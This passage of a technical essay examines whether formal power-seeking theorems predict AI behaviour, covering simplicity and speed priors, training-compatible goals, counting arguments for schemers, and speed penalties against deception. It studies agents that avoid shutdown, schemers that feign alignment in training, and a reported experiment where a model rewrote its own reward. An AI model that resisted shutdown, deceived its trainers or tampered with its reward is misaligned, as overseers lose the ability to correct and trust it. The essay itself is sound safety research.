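The commenter replied that even odds between any two plans don't determine how likely each first action is. An agent could be equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans and still nearly always begin by improving its technology, if most of the best plans begin that way. The commenter also described a case without either bias, in which nothing is random and every first action leaves the same number of later actions. Improving technology makes each later edit to the world ten times larger. If the values of all histories are independent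 and have the same distribution, improving technology first should gain no advantage, since it leads to as many histories as any other first action. A smooth goal changes this, because small edits lead to places that are nearly alike, while large edits lead to places that differ.

In a toy version, the agent first chooses between small and large edits, and each choice leaves two possible results. The rewards for the two small-edit results have correlation 0.9, and those for the large-edit results are independent. The agent chooses large edits about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if all the rewards were independent. The figure approaches two thirds as the small edits become indistinguishable. Correlation therefore makes a choice among a hundred similar fruits nearly worthless and makes it valuable to be able to reach very different outcomes. This seems closer to what people ordinarily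 mean by power than a count of options does.

Thorstad takes Gallow's results to show that arguments about power-seeking need substantive assumptions about agents' desires, and argues that the objections to the orbit theorems support the same lesson. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also cite Gallow, and consider it an open question exactly how strong such arguments are. They add that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor. The smooth example supports Thorstad's general point, because its 62% comes entirely from an assumption about which outcomes agents value alike.

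### Options that power cannot rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, assumes less. It allows utilities to be correlated if their distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions and gives constant utility functions probability zero. For example, the utilities of all outcomes can be equally correlated. The example of the two similar fruits fails the first condition, because its distribution treats "off" differently from the fruits.

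Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. Position A can offer more power than position B in four senses, which support different predictions about an agent choosing between the two positions.

| What A offers | Prediction |
|---|---|
| All of B's lotteries and more | A is strictly likelier |
| All of B's lotteries in the interior of its own set | The agent chooses A with probability 1 |
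| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries and more | A is at least as likely |
| A relabelled copy in the interior of its own set | A is strictly likelier |

"Interior" means that the agent in A could shift any of those lotteries slightly in every direction. Continuing in the off-switch environment belongs in the third row because "cherry" is a relabelled copy of "off" but lies at the edge of the set of lotteries available after continuing.

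The third row gives only a weak guarantee because an extra lottery in A may not make the agent more likely to choose A. Suppose B gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A offers two lotteries over the same outcomes. One has probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is B with the first two swapped, and the other has 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The agent chooses B if it prefers the first outcome to the second and A if it prefers the second, so the odds are even despite A's extra lottery.

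Many pairs of positions don't fit any row, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could cover them. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

An easy-to-please agent, with utility 1 for every outcome except one, gets 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Permuting outcomes can't turn one kind of agent into the other. Distributions concentrated near either kind satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions, so any ranking of the two positions gives a wrong prediction for one kind of agent. Favoring utility functions with short descriptions doesn't settle which position to rank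 higher, because "all but one" and "only one" are about equally short.

Near-absolute power is an exception. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position can be better for any utility function. If an agent can bring about any outcome with probability 0.99, and its utilities run from 0 to 1, its expected utility is at least 0.99. Almost any agent would want to be in that position if getting there had no downside. But if the attempt carried a 30% risk of the worst outcome, an agent that could get a utility of 0.8 without trying would decline. Tarsney therefore expects the result to predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where no agent can hope to get close to absolute power and seeking it is risky.

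This result has an advantage over the orbit theorems because it holds for each goal separately, so it doesn't depend on how we weight goals. Suppose that the stop-over state in the off-switch environment also led to "off". At γ = 1, continuing would then be optimal for every reward function, however simple. But shutting down at once would be equally good for goals that favour "off", and for the constant goals that Tarsney excludes and a simplicity prior may favour. With γ below 1, an agent with a reward of 1 at "off" and 0 elsewhere would strictly prefer to shut down immediately, because continuing would delay the reward.

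Gallow warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even the elementary results imply something about behaviour, since an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it. But Tarsney doesn't claim that one agent's power must come at another's expense. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggest, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

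### Smooth rewards and short programs

Favoring smooth rewards and favoring rewards with short descriptions both give less weight to patternless goals. In an environment with a million states, an arbitrary table of zeros and ones would need about a million bits. A reward built from ten features with eight-bit weights would need 80 bits for the weights, plus a program that computes the features. A constant reward is perfectly smooth, and its description is nearly the shortest possible.

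Some other goals are simple by description length or by smoothness, but not by both. The rule "1 in even-numbered states, 0 in odd-numbered ones" is very short, but it gives neighbouring states opposite rewards. A gently varying reward can have weights with thousands of patternless digits, which make its description long without making it less smooth.

The disagreement between smoothness and simplicity matters most for a goal that singles out one state. Suppose "off" differs from a neighbouring state only in whether a power light is on, and a smooth distribution gives their standard normal rewards a correlation of 0.99. The difference between the two rewards then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. For the reward at "off" to be higher by at least 1, the difference must be about seven standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion. A simplicity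 prior may still rank the goal "1 at off, 0 elsewhere" among the most likely, because a program for it may take only a few bits.

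## Penalising goals that are slow to compute

A short program can take a very long time to run. Consider the goal "1 for every chess position that White wins with best play, 0 for the rest". Its program fits in a few pages of code because it only has to apply the rules and search through every continuation, but no computer could finish that search. A simplicity prior still gives this goal a high weight. An agent that has to evaluate its goal while acting couldn't use it, so there is some reason to weight goals by running time as well as length.

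Leonid Levin's measure Kt does this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that output x,

where t(p) is the number of steps p takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 120, the same as a 110-bit program that runs for a thousand.

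### Two speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a probability distribution, the speed prior. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* defines it through an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more time. An output's probability is the sum over all phases of 2^(−i) times the total of 2^(−|p|) for the programs that produce it in phase i.

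Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that up to a constant factor this equals

S(R) = the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t(p) over all programs p that output R.

Length therefore counts twice, once in the weight of the program and once in the phase it has to wait for. They proposed a variant that follows Kt more directly:

S_Kt(R) = the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t(p) over the same programs.

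One of their results carries over to goals easily. The outputs that no program can produce within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t under S_Kt. This follows from Kraft's inequality, because each program p that produces such an output has a weight of at most 2^(−|p|)/t. Slow goals can still make up a large share of the weight on all goals, though. If all the reward functions for an environment together have a weight of only 2^(−20), the bound doesn't rule out that all of this weight is on slow ones until t exceeds about a million.

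Filan and colleagues also proved that a predictor based on S_Kt makes only logarithmically many errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time. As with the choice of machine, this result helps with prediction but not with goals.

Their results on computability are more useful here, since both speed priors, unlike the simplicity prior, are computable. With Schmidhuber's prior, everything that FAST has not found after k phases has a total weight of at most 2^(−k). Twenty phases take about 40 million steps and leave less than a millionth of the weight unaccounted for. A running tally of the weight for shutdown and for survival would therefore have a known margin of error at every stage. But the weights being compared may be tiny. A goal with a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a weight of about 2^(−50), so FAST would need more than 50 phases, or some 10^17 steps, to settle a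 comparison between such goals. For S_Kt, the bound on the remaining weight is 2/(k + 1), and reducing it to 1% would take over 10^62 steps.

The two priors also treat patternless goals very differently. Under S_Kt, the program that copies random bits into the reward table keeps a fixed share of the weight when the number of states N is on the side tape, because printing any table takes at least N steps and copying takes only a small multiple of that. Under Schmidhuber's prior, nearly all tables of N random bits need programs of at least N − 10 bits, and the doubled length cuts their combined weight to at most 2^(−(N − 10)), which is close to zero for a thousand states. Turner and colleagues' counting relied on such tables, so it describes a negligible part of that prior.

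### What a permutation costs when time counts

Turner's theorem for simplicity priors put extra code and a program q for the permutation φ in front of each goal that favours the weaker action. Running time adds a factor to the bound. If the original program takes t(p) steps, and finding and applying φ takes another T, the new program's weight under S_Kt is

2^(−(|h| + |q|)) · t(p)/(t(p) + T)

times that of the original, where h is the fixed code as before.

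The proof relied on a short program that finds φ by trying every permutation of the states. With n states there are n! permutations, so even if each test takes only one step, the search can add as many as log₂(n!) bits to Kt. Specifying φ by its position in a list of all permutations takes the same number of bits, so the search has no advantage over specifying φ directly.

| States | Searching all permutations, or writing φ out | Naming two states to swap |
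|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 20 | 61.1 bits | 8.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 8,530 bits | 19.9 bits |

Without a time penalty, the guarantee didn't depend on the environment, because every program could read the environment from a side tape. Penalising the search's running time makes the guarantee depend on the number of states again.

The penalty can be smaller than the table suggests. If a goal already takes longer to compute than the search, adding the search at most doubles the total time, so the penalty grows by at most one bit. The search may also end early. In the off-switch environment at γ = 1, a suitable permutation must swap "off" with one of the fruits and either leave the other three states alone or swap two of them. Eight of the 120 permutations qualify, so a search in random order would need around 15 tests, which adds 3.9 bits instead of 6.9. Under Schmidhuber's prior,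 where length counts double, searching for φ adds a smaller penalty than writing it out. For 20 states, searching adds about 61 bits, not counting the search program itself, while writing φ out adds 122.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid this penalty in general. *Tight Lower Bounds on Graph Embedding Problems* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) proves that deciding whether one network contains a copy of another takes, in the worst case, about as long as trying every mapping. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how hard logical puzzles are. Finding φ is a similar problem, although the power-seeking theorems compare lists of visits to states, not just the arrows between states. It may be much easier in environments with a regular layout.

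Shutdown needs only a swap of two states, and looking up two entries in a table takes little time compared with printing the whole table. If the swap at most doubles the running time, it adds at most one bit to the 19.9 for a thousand states. Leaving aside the fixed code, power-seeking goals then have at least about one two-millionth of the weight of the goals that favour shutdown. Turner had remarked that the altered program in the Minesweeper example also takes little longer to run than the safe one. This is true of swapping coordinates or two states, but not of the exhaustive search that the general proof used.

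A runtime penalty can't turn any of these bounds into a majority. The time factor is always below 1, so the contributions from all the permutations still add up to less than the original weight.

### Which goals are quick?

Suppose a world consists of a million cells, each on or off, and the agent can look up any cell directly. A goal may depend on one cell, on how many cells are on, or on how many are on after a long simulation. The table compares the weights of these three goals, assuming their fixed instructions are equally long and ignoring the time needed to read a cell's number.

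| Goal | Extra bits | Steps | Weight under S_Kt | Weight under Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first cell is on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One particular numbered cell is on | 20 | 1 | 2^(−20) | 2^(−40) |
| Number of cells that are on | 0 | 2^20 | 2^(−20) | 2^(−20) |
| The same, after simulating a million steps | 0 | 2^40 | 2^(−40) | 2^(−40) |

The penalty clearly favours the first cell over the sum. But most cells need a number to identify them, and under S_Kt that number costs as much as adding up the whole world. The million single-cell goals still outweigh the sum by a million to one when taken together. Under Schmidhuber's prior the sum has as much weight as all of them combined. (On a machine that must move along a tape to reach a cell, distant cells are slow to read as well, and local goals lose part of their advantage.)

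A speed penalty tends to favour conditions that an agent can check locally, though how strongly depends on the prior and the machine. In the off-switch environment, there is no sign that these goals are also modest. "1 at off", "1 at cherry" and "1 at apple" each require one comparison, so the penalty divides all three weights by the same number and doesn't change the odds. With equally long programs, if detecting shutdown from a power light takes one step and recognising a fruit takes 1,000, the probability of continuing falls from 2/3 to 0.2%. If recognising a fruit takes one step and confirming shutdown takes 1,000, the probability rises to 99.95%.

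Even a reward that depends on only one sensor can make resources valuable. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step the sensor is on, and the sensor fails permanently with probability 1% per step. At γ = 0.99, leaving it alone is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Spare parts and a second power supply would cut the risk to 0.1% and raise the value to about 91. The agent would do better to get them even if it first had to keep the sensor switched off, and safe from failure, for 59 steps. Checking the reward takes one computational step, but anything in the world that could affect the sensor matters to the agent.

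No theorem establishes whether goals that are quick to compute favour power-seeking more or less than slow ones. The nearest result is about penalising the memory used by an agent's model of where its reward comes from. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) calls such a model benign if the rewards in an episode don't depend on events outside the agent's room that its actions in that episode caused. The paper assumes that a sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true environment, because it has to represent the outside world as well as the room. It then proves that the probability of the agent eventually settling permanently on benign models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes extreme.

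The argument depends mostly on this assumption. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version, supports it with data showing that successful learning agents use more memory in larger environments. That is reasonable evidence that larger systems take more memory to model. It doesn't cover the sensor, whose reward depends on events elsewhere, so an accurate model has to include them.

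### Checking a goal and planning for it

The sensor example separates the time a planner takes to run from the time it takes to compute the reward, which are easy to confuse when using a speed prior over reward functions. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post about learned agents, describes a planner as a loop that proposes an action, simulates the result, scores it with the goal and keeps the best action so far. The running time is then roughly the number of candidate actions multiplied by the time needed to simulate and score each one. A speed prior over reward functions penalises only the scoring time.

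A planner that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps has about a million possible plans. If the simulator updates a million cells at every step, simulating one plan takes ten million operations. Counting the cells that are on at the end adds another million operations, while reading one sensor adds just one. These two goals differed by 20 bits in the earlier table, but they differ by only log₂(1.1), or 0.14 bits, when we count the planner's total running time. A local goal saves much more time if the planner can skip simulating cells too far away to affect the sensor within ten steps, but an agent that plans further ahead has to simulate more of the world.

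Some goals are quick to check but extremely hard to achieve. An agent can check whether two numbers are the prime factors of a given 600-digit number by multiplying them and testing that both are prime. Finding the factors can take vastly longer, so an agent with this goal could use all the computers it could get. A penalty on evaluation time doesn't discourage such goals. The power-seeking theorems also leave out the computation needed for planning, because they assume that the agent already has an optimal policy.

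Penalising the running time of the whole agent would count against long plans of every kind. But that is a prior over agents rather than goals, and it may favour an agent with no explicit goal. A commenter also doubted the post's sketch, which cleanly separates the goal from the planner, since nobody knows how to train a general planner that way.

### Would a speed penalty rule out deception?

Most discussion of speed penalties in AI safety concerns deceptive agents, which behave well during training so that training won't change their goals, and pursue those goals later. Such an agent has to work out that it should pretend to share the training goal, and keep checking whether to stop pretending. An agent that simply wants to do the task can skip both steps.

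Carlsmith estimates that in a network that takes up to 10,000 steps per input, deciding to play along would use 0.1% of the available computation if it took ten steps. The simpler goal that deception allows would save at most about 0.0001% of a large model's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the benefit in simplicity, but that both effects could be too small to matter given the noise in training.

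The comparison reverses under Kt. Ten steps on top of 10,000 add log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits, so making the goal a single bit shorter outweighs them. The argument against deception therefore needs a much harsher penalty on time than Levin's. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* makes the same dependence explicit as an exchange rate between length and time, and argues that storing a useful fact is usually penalised less than working it out again each time. The post presents this as an intuition and includes a request for evidence.

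The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to maximum or average running time. Paul Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, points out that a limit on the maximum leaves spare time on easy tasks. If the limit is 100 steps and a task needs 40, an agent can use the other 60 for scheming. A penalty on average running time would count those 60 steps. Both penalties are weaker if the agent has memory, because it can store the conclusion "play along" instead of deriving it again.

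The AI researcher Evan Hubinger raises the most serious objection. For a sufficiently varied set of tasks, the fastest program may be one that searches for a new program to solve each task. The penalty makes this search fast, but the search may select programs for simplicity, and those programs could be deceptive. One reply is that a table of ready-made answers would be faster still. Hubinger answers that with enough tasks, the table takes more computation than learning. Both claims are plausible for some sets of tasks, and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, which reviews the dispute, warns that many of the arguments on either side lack formal proofs.

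Even if a speed penalty counts against deception, it need not favour agents that want what their designers intended. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that it might favour agents that pursue reward directly over deceptive ones, since the direct reward-seekers can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful. Habits tied to particular situations might be faster than either.

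## Goals selected by training

Developers choose a reward for training a neural network, but they don't write a goal into it directly. The trained agent may end up with a goal that differs from the reward, or with nothing that could properly be called a goal. A weighting of goals describes such an agent only if training favours goals in roughly the same way as the weighting does.

### Goals that fit the training data

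*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind, divides an environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's actions optimal in the states it visited. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the training levels always have the coin at the far end, so the set includes both a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and a reward of 1 for reaching the end. When the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the end.

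Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and that all goals in the set are equally likely. They then put the agent in an unfamiliar state where one action certainly leads to shutdown, and the agent never experienced shutdown in training. They also assume that rewards can't be negative and that the agent can't get back to any training state.

In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward of a recurrent state (one it can keep returning to) repeatedly. If γ is high enough, the discounted number of visits to such a state is more than 1. If a goal then makes shutdown optimal, its reward for shutdown must be higher than its reward for the recurrent state, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent stay on. The swap changes only the rewards of unvisited states, so the new goal should still fit the training data. If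 n recurrent states are available for the swap, Theorem 3.6 for retargetable agents implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown.

The off-switch environment has two recurrent states besides "off", so the guarantee is 2/3 when γ is above 1/2. The actual figure can be much higher. With uniform IID rewards and γ = 0.9, the agent shuts down only if

R(off) > R(stop-over) + 9·max(R(cherry), R(apple)),

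which has a probability of 1/972. In the model of Turner and colleagues, where "off" keeps paying, the probability is 0.35. Most of the difference comes from deciding that a switched-off agent gets paid once. That is reasonable for many goals, but it nearly rules out an agent that values staying off.

The proof also needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramár don't list. Suppose that in training the agent could either take a coin worth 1 per step for ever or go through a door to the off-switch environment, and that it always took the coin. A goal that gives 5 at "off" and 0 at both fruits fits this behaviour. At γ = 0.9, the coin is worth 9 and going through the door to shut down is worth about 4. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "cherry" makes the door worth about 36, so an agent with the swapped goal would have gone through the door. The swapped goal therefore doesn't fit the training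 data, and the proof fails at that step. This problem doesn't arise if the agent can't reach the unfamiliar region from its training states.

Thorstad's objection that swapped goals are "motivationally inert" is weaker here than against the earlier theorems, because nobody knows which compatible goal the agent has. But the argument now depends on the assumption that each compatible goal is equally likely to be drawn.

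### Replacing the equal draw

Turner objected to the draw soon after the result appeared, citing a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. A reward function that fits this training can assign any rewards in other mazes, and most such functions wouldn't send the mouse to the top right or to the cheese. But the trained network tended to steer the mouse to the top right, and sometimes to the cheese. Krakovna replied that the theorem predicts only power-seeking, which can be predicted without knowing what else the agent will do.

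The reply is consistent, but I doubt it is enough, because both predictions come from the same draw of rewards. The prediction about the cheese is wrong because the draw makes rewards in unfamiliar states unrelated to rewards in familiar ones, and the prediction about shutdown could be wrong for the same reason.

A simplicity prior favors goals with short programs. "1 at the cheese" is a short program that covers every maze, while a table that assigns rewards differently outside the training mazes takes many more bits. Suppose we keep the compatible set but weight each goal by 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. The guarantee of n/(n + 1) disappears, because each swap adds to the length of the program and so lowers the goal's weight. By Kraft's inequality, the swapped versions of a goal can't be guaranteed as much combined weight as the goal itself, however large n is.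 With 1,000 recurrent states, the guaranteed share falls from 99.9% to less than half.

Trivial goals also become a problem, because a constant reward is compatible with any training behaviour and has a very short description. The remedy, as in the earlier cherry test, is to ask how probable the observed behaviour is under each goal.

That remedy doesn't remove the goal "1 at the coin, 0 elsewhere", which explains the training behaviour perfectly. If the unfamiliar region has no coins, this goal gives 0 to everything there, so shutdown and survival are tied. In their proposition about swaps, Krakovna and Kramár claim that if shutdown is optimal, its reward must be strictly higher than the recurrent state's, which is false when both are 0. Such ties have probability zero if rewards are drawn uniformly from a continuous range, but a simplicity prior may give them much of the weight.

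The choice of training tasks matters too. The cherry-delivering agent of an earlier section could have a goal that made it stay on after the delivery, shut down, or be indifferent between the two. If its owner also rewards it for shutting down after each delivery, the first goal no longer fits the training. The theorem also stops applying, because it requires a shutdown state that the agent never visited in training. Under an equal draw, this training gives only a little information about how "off" compares with unfamiliar states. With uniform IID rewards, for example, knowing only that "off" beats one familiar state raises its chance of beating a given unfamiliar one from 1/2 to 2/3, but its chance of beating all of 1,000 unfamiliar ones is still only about 0.2%. Under a simplicity prior, the training may give much more information, because "off is best once the job is done" is a short rule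 that also applies in new states. However, an agent that shuts down only because it is being trained would behave the same way during training.

### How much a few bits matter

Carlsmith calls an agent a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. According to the simplicity argument for expecting schemers, a great many long-term goals would motivate scheming. Training can therefore select the simplest of them, whereas an agent that wants what its designers specified must have that particular goal, which may be complicated.

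Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "simple". One is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python. This is close to description length and depends on the language in the same way. The other, which Carlsmith prefers, is how many of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) the algorithm uses.

A simpler goal seems to save very few parameters. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to represent honesty too. A simpler goal reduces only the extra parameters needed to make a concept the goal once the model already represents it. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code can pick one out with about 50 bits. At one parameter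 per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Under a simplicity prior, however, a goal that takes 50 fewer bits to specify gets 2^50, or about 10^15, times as much weight. Carlsmith's estimate and the simplicity prior can therefore lead to completely different predictions about what training will produce, even with the same number of bits. The predictions depend on how many extra bits it takes to halve a goal's chance of being learned, which is not known.

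The table shows the effect of different answers. The last column uses the weighted counting inequality for an agent with 1,000 recurrent states, assuming that each swap adds at most 20 bits.

| Extra bits that halve a goal's weight | Advantage from saving 50 bits | Guaranteed share for avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplicity prior) | 10^15 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 34 million | 49% |
| 10 | 32 | 99.6% |
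| 50 | 2 | 99.9% |

(Below the first row, the list of goals has to be finite, or the weights could add up to infinity.)

A mild preference for simplicity therefore brings the majority back, but it does so by putting nearly all the weight on patternless reward tables, the goals that failed to predict what the mouse would do. This happens because the number of possible tables roughly doubles with each extra bit, while their weights might halve only every ten bits. Carlsmith's picture avoids this by counting only the model's concepts as possible goals. The result then depends on what share of those concepts would give the agent a reason to stay on, and on whether a hundred similar concepts count as a hundred goals or as one.

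There is also reason to doubt that the preference for simple goals is strong. If training selected hard for simple goals and its starting point didn't matter, we should expect schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith's example is an agent that wants to maximise hydrogen even though its training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and so do I. People who worry about scheming usually imagine goals with some connection to training, such as wanting gold for ever. One could reply that whatever is prominent in training becomes simpler for the network to pursue, but this would also favour the intended goal.

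Strong selection for simplicity also weakens the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well during training to protect its goal, but this doesn't work if training keeps simplifying the goal anyway.

### Counting schemers

An older argument for expecting schemers leaves out simplicity altogether. Schemers can have almost any goal and other agents can't, so there are more possible schemers, and training will probably produce one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this argument, which they take from Carlsmith's report. (Carlsmith describes it there without accepting it in quite this form.)

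Counting functions this way can give badly wrong predictions about ordinary learning. A function of seven binary inputs has 128 possible input combinations. If its output is also binary and a network trains on 64 of these combinations, 2^64 functions fit the training data perfectly. Only about one in 220 billion of them gets at least 58 of the other 64 combinations right. If training picked a fitting function at random, networks would almost never do well on data they haven't seen, but they often do.

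Several people replied to Belrose and Pope that nobody should have been counting functions at all. One commenter said this kind of count is never sound, and proposed using the prior closest to deep learning that still allows theoretical calculation. Another doubted that any serious earlier argument had weighted all functions equally, since "complexity" or "bits" appeared in nearly all of them. Someone then asked whether the argument from instrumental convergence (the idea that most goals call for similar means, such as gaining power) was also unsound, because it counts functions too. The first commenter thought a valid version existed.

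The original argument relied entirely on the variety of possible goals, which matters only up to a fixed limit under a simplicity prior. Suppose all candidate agents share the same planner and world model. Describing an honest agent then takes g more bits for the intended goal. Describing a schemer takes s more bits for the reasoning that makes it play along, plus the bits for any long-term goal. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the long-term goals sum to at most 1, so the schemers' combined weight is at most 2^(−s), compared with 2^(−g) for the honest agent. If g is 50 and s is 60, the schemers have less than a thousandth of the honest agent's weight, even if there are infinitely many of them. If s is 20, they could have up to about a billion times its weight.

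Whether s is large is debatable. Deception requires long-term planning that honesty doesn't, but a defender of the argument pointed out that a powerful agent needs to be able to plan anyway. Critics of the restated version objected more basically that it assumes a network splits neatly into a world model, a planner and a slot for a goal, and that we can learn something from description length about what networks learn. The symbols make these guesses look more certain than they are. Belrose said the simplicity in question was "definitely" not the Solomonoff prior (the simplicity prior used here), and was still trying to work out in what sense networks favour simple functions. Belrose also granted that "no evidence" could mean a negligible amount.

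### Simple functions and simple goals

According to Carlsmith, the main evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from work by Mingard and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. They treated training as roughly equivalent to drawing random parameters and keeping those that fit the data. If so, training is more likely to produce the functions that random parameters tend to produce. In an experiment on a fully connected network with several binary inputs and one binary output, simpler functions were more probable. The measure of simplicity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string repeats its own patterns.

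A single artificial neuron shows the effect on a small scale. It has two binary inputs and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent standard normal variables, each of the two constant functions has a probability of about 27.7%, compared with 6.25% if all 16 functions were equally likely. The function that outputs 1 only when the inputs differ has a short description, but its probability is zero because no values of w₁, w₂ and b produce it. Larger networks can compute this function, so the example exaggerates, but it shows that a function with a short description needn't be simple for a network.

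Theory doesn't close this gap. Mingard cites Levin's bound, which limits a function's probability to at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. Complicated functions must therefore be unlikely, but simple ones can be unlikely too. Carlsmith also suspects that the bound is almost uninformative, because it seems to hold for any distribution over parameters, since any probable function has a short code once the distribution is given. The experiments are better evidence because they measure simplicity independently.

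Even a strong preference for simple functions wouldn't amount to a preference for simple goals. A function here maps what the network sees to what it does. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but a table of the best move in every position has few repeated patterns, so its Lempel–Ziv complexity is high. "Always move right" has a very repetitive table. A network that favours repetitive tables should prefer running to the right over looking for coins, whichever goal is shorter to write down. (Description length would treat the chess table as simple, because a short program can compute it by search, but a network has no room for that search.)

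Carlsmith adds that one explanation for the preference for simplicity doesn't apply to goals. A learner that favours simple functions does well because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. But there is no true goal for the network to discover, so favouring simple goals wouldn't help it in the same way.

A preference for simple functions does not favour survival either. If an output of 1 means "continue" and 0 means "shut down", the neuron has a 27.7% chance of continuing on every input and the same chance of shutting down on every input.

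### Turner's later verdict

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post that had explained the IID version of the theorems. In the note, Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and its picture of reward cripplingly unrealistic. In 2024 Turner also disavowed the speculation in the post on simplicity priors.

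This change of mind rests on an argument that reward is generally not what a trained agent wants. In common training methods, reward changes the network so that the computations that led to it become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever made the robot notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that it could change its network by pressing the button, it has no obvious reason to want to, since its training was all about rubbish. Selecting for high reward doesn't guarantee an agent that wants reward either. If the agent gets reward only by reaching the one red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

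Turner now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than in 2022, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce such agents spontaneously. In one experiment, Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

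This argument doesn't directly refute Krakovna and Kramár, because they never assume that the agent's goal is its training reward. Turner's objection to them was that a trained network may not contain any reward function that it maximises. One commenter answered that a network can behave as if it maximised a reward function without storing one. That is true but uninformative, because any behaviour fits some reward function. To predict what the network will do in a new situation, we still need to know which of the reward functions that fit its behaviour are likely.

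Retargetability can avoid the problem, because the goal parameter in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can be the reward used in training. Suppose that rewarding rubbish collection produces a robot that stays on to collect rubbish, and that rewarding shutdown produces one that shuts down. The counting argument requires only that swapping the rewards swaps the behaviour, so it doesn't depend on what goals the robot has, if any. Turner thought that this version, unlike the original, had a chance of applying to realistic training.

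Here the weights apply to the rewards that developers choose. A preference for short descriptions is probably most justified in this case, since people write these rewards out. But a developer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can reward it for doing so. Whether such training carries over to unfamiliar situations depends on the learning algorithm, and finding out takes experiments.

Others have tried to avoid assumptions about goals by weighting plans instead. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger imagined drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological feat. Bensinger argued that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, whatever the planner was like. Turner answered in January 2026 that weighting plans by length is itself an assumption about how an AI chooses among them. An AI averse to lying would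 choose a different plan from an AI that hates people, even if both chose from the same list.
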